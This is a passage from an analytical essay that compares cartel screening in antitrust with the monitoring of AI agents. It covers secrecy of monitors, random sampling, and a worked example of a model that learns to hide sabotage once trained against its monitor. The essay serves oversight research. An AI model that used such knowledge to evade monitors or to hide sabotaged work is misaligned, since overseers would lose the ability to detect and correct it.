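Defenders have an advantage when attackers have to learn by trial and error on the live system. The advantage is smaller against an attacker who needs only a few attempts or whose earlier attempts the provider cannot see. Brown and colleagues accept that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

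### Should screens be secret?

The OECD (2013) lists evasion among the main challenges for screening programs, which is a reason to keep screens secret. But people accused because of a screen need to be able to challenge it, and in its 2022 note on screening, the OECD advises authorities to disclose their econometric methods and assumptions to the parties. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check how often a screen flags the innocent.

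An overseer could publish the type of test, its error rates and the way to appeal, but keep the exact thresholds and the choice of episodes secret. Live suspicion scores seem especially worth protecting, because an attacker could use them to check after each attempt whether a change had helped. Random sampling protects a monitor even if everyone knows the rate, because an agent that knows the monitor checks a quarter of its actions still doesn't know which ones.

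Safe tests depend less on secrecy. In Ortner and colleagues' model, firms know both the test and its date, and the main results also hold if the date is random. Knowing the test can help a cartel adapt, but doesn't let the cartel use it against honest firms or defectors.

Secrecy may also protect screens for AI agents less well than screens for cartels. Harrington's cartels learn slowly because each new one may start with no knowledge of detection. A new model may have learned about monitoring from published research in its training data, and all its instances would share that knowledge. Anthropic's confidence in its monitoring depends partly on the model not knowing how the monitoring works. That confidence should therefore fall as more descriptions of the system become public, unless Anthropic has tested the monitoring against a model that knows the details.

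### Training a model against its screen

As Anderson warns, a model may also learn to hide its misbehavior if developers penalize it for whatever a monitor catches.

Suppose a model sabotages 100 of every 1,000 tasks and the monitor catches 80 of those 100. After training, the monitor flags nothing. If the model stopped the kinds of sabotage that the monitor could catch, 20 sabotaged tasks remain. If it replaced them with kinds the monitor misses, there are still 100. The monitor's results are the same in both cases, and its 80% recall from before training no longer applies.

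Kawai and Nakabayashi could tell that bidders who passed their test were not necessarily competing, because they also had data on prices, quality and hopeless bids. A developer also needs evidence that played no part in training. It could reserve a second monitor for checking the finished model, or have people examine a random sample of important work in detail. The second monitor should work differently from the first, since a model that has learned to evade one monitor may also evade a similar one.

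Safe tests would make better training signals than ordinary screens because they would seldom penalize honest work. A monitor that often flags legitimate security research could teach a model to avoid such work or make it look more ordinary, which would make real misuse harder to tell from legitimate work. But training with even a safe test would still reward a dishonest model for learning to pass it.

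A reserved monitor loses value if the developer uses it too often. A developer who keeps discarding the models it flags and training new ones will eventually select a model it doesn't flag, even if no model was ever trained against the monitor. The developer should record how many models failed before one passed, because a pass on the twentieth attempt is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first.
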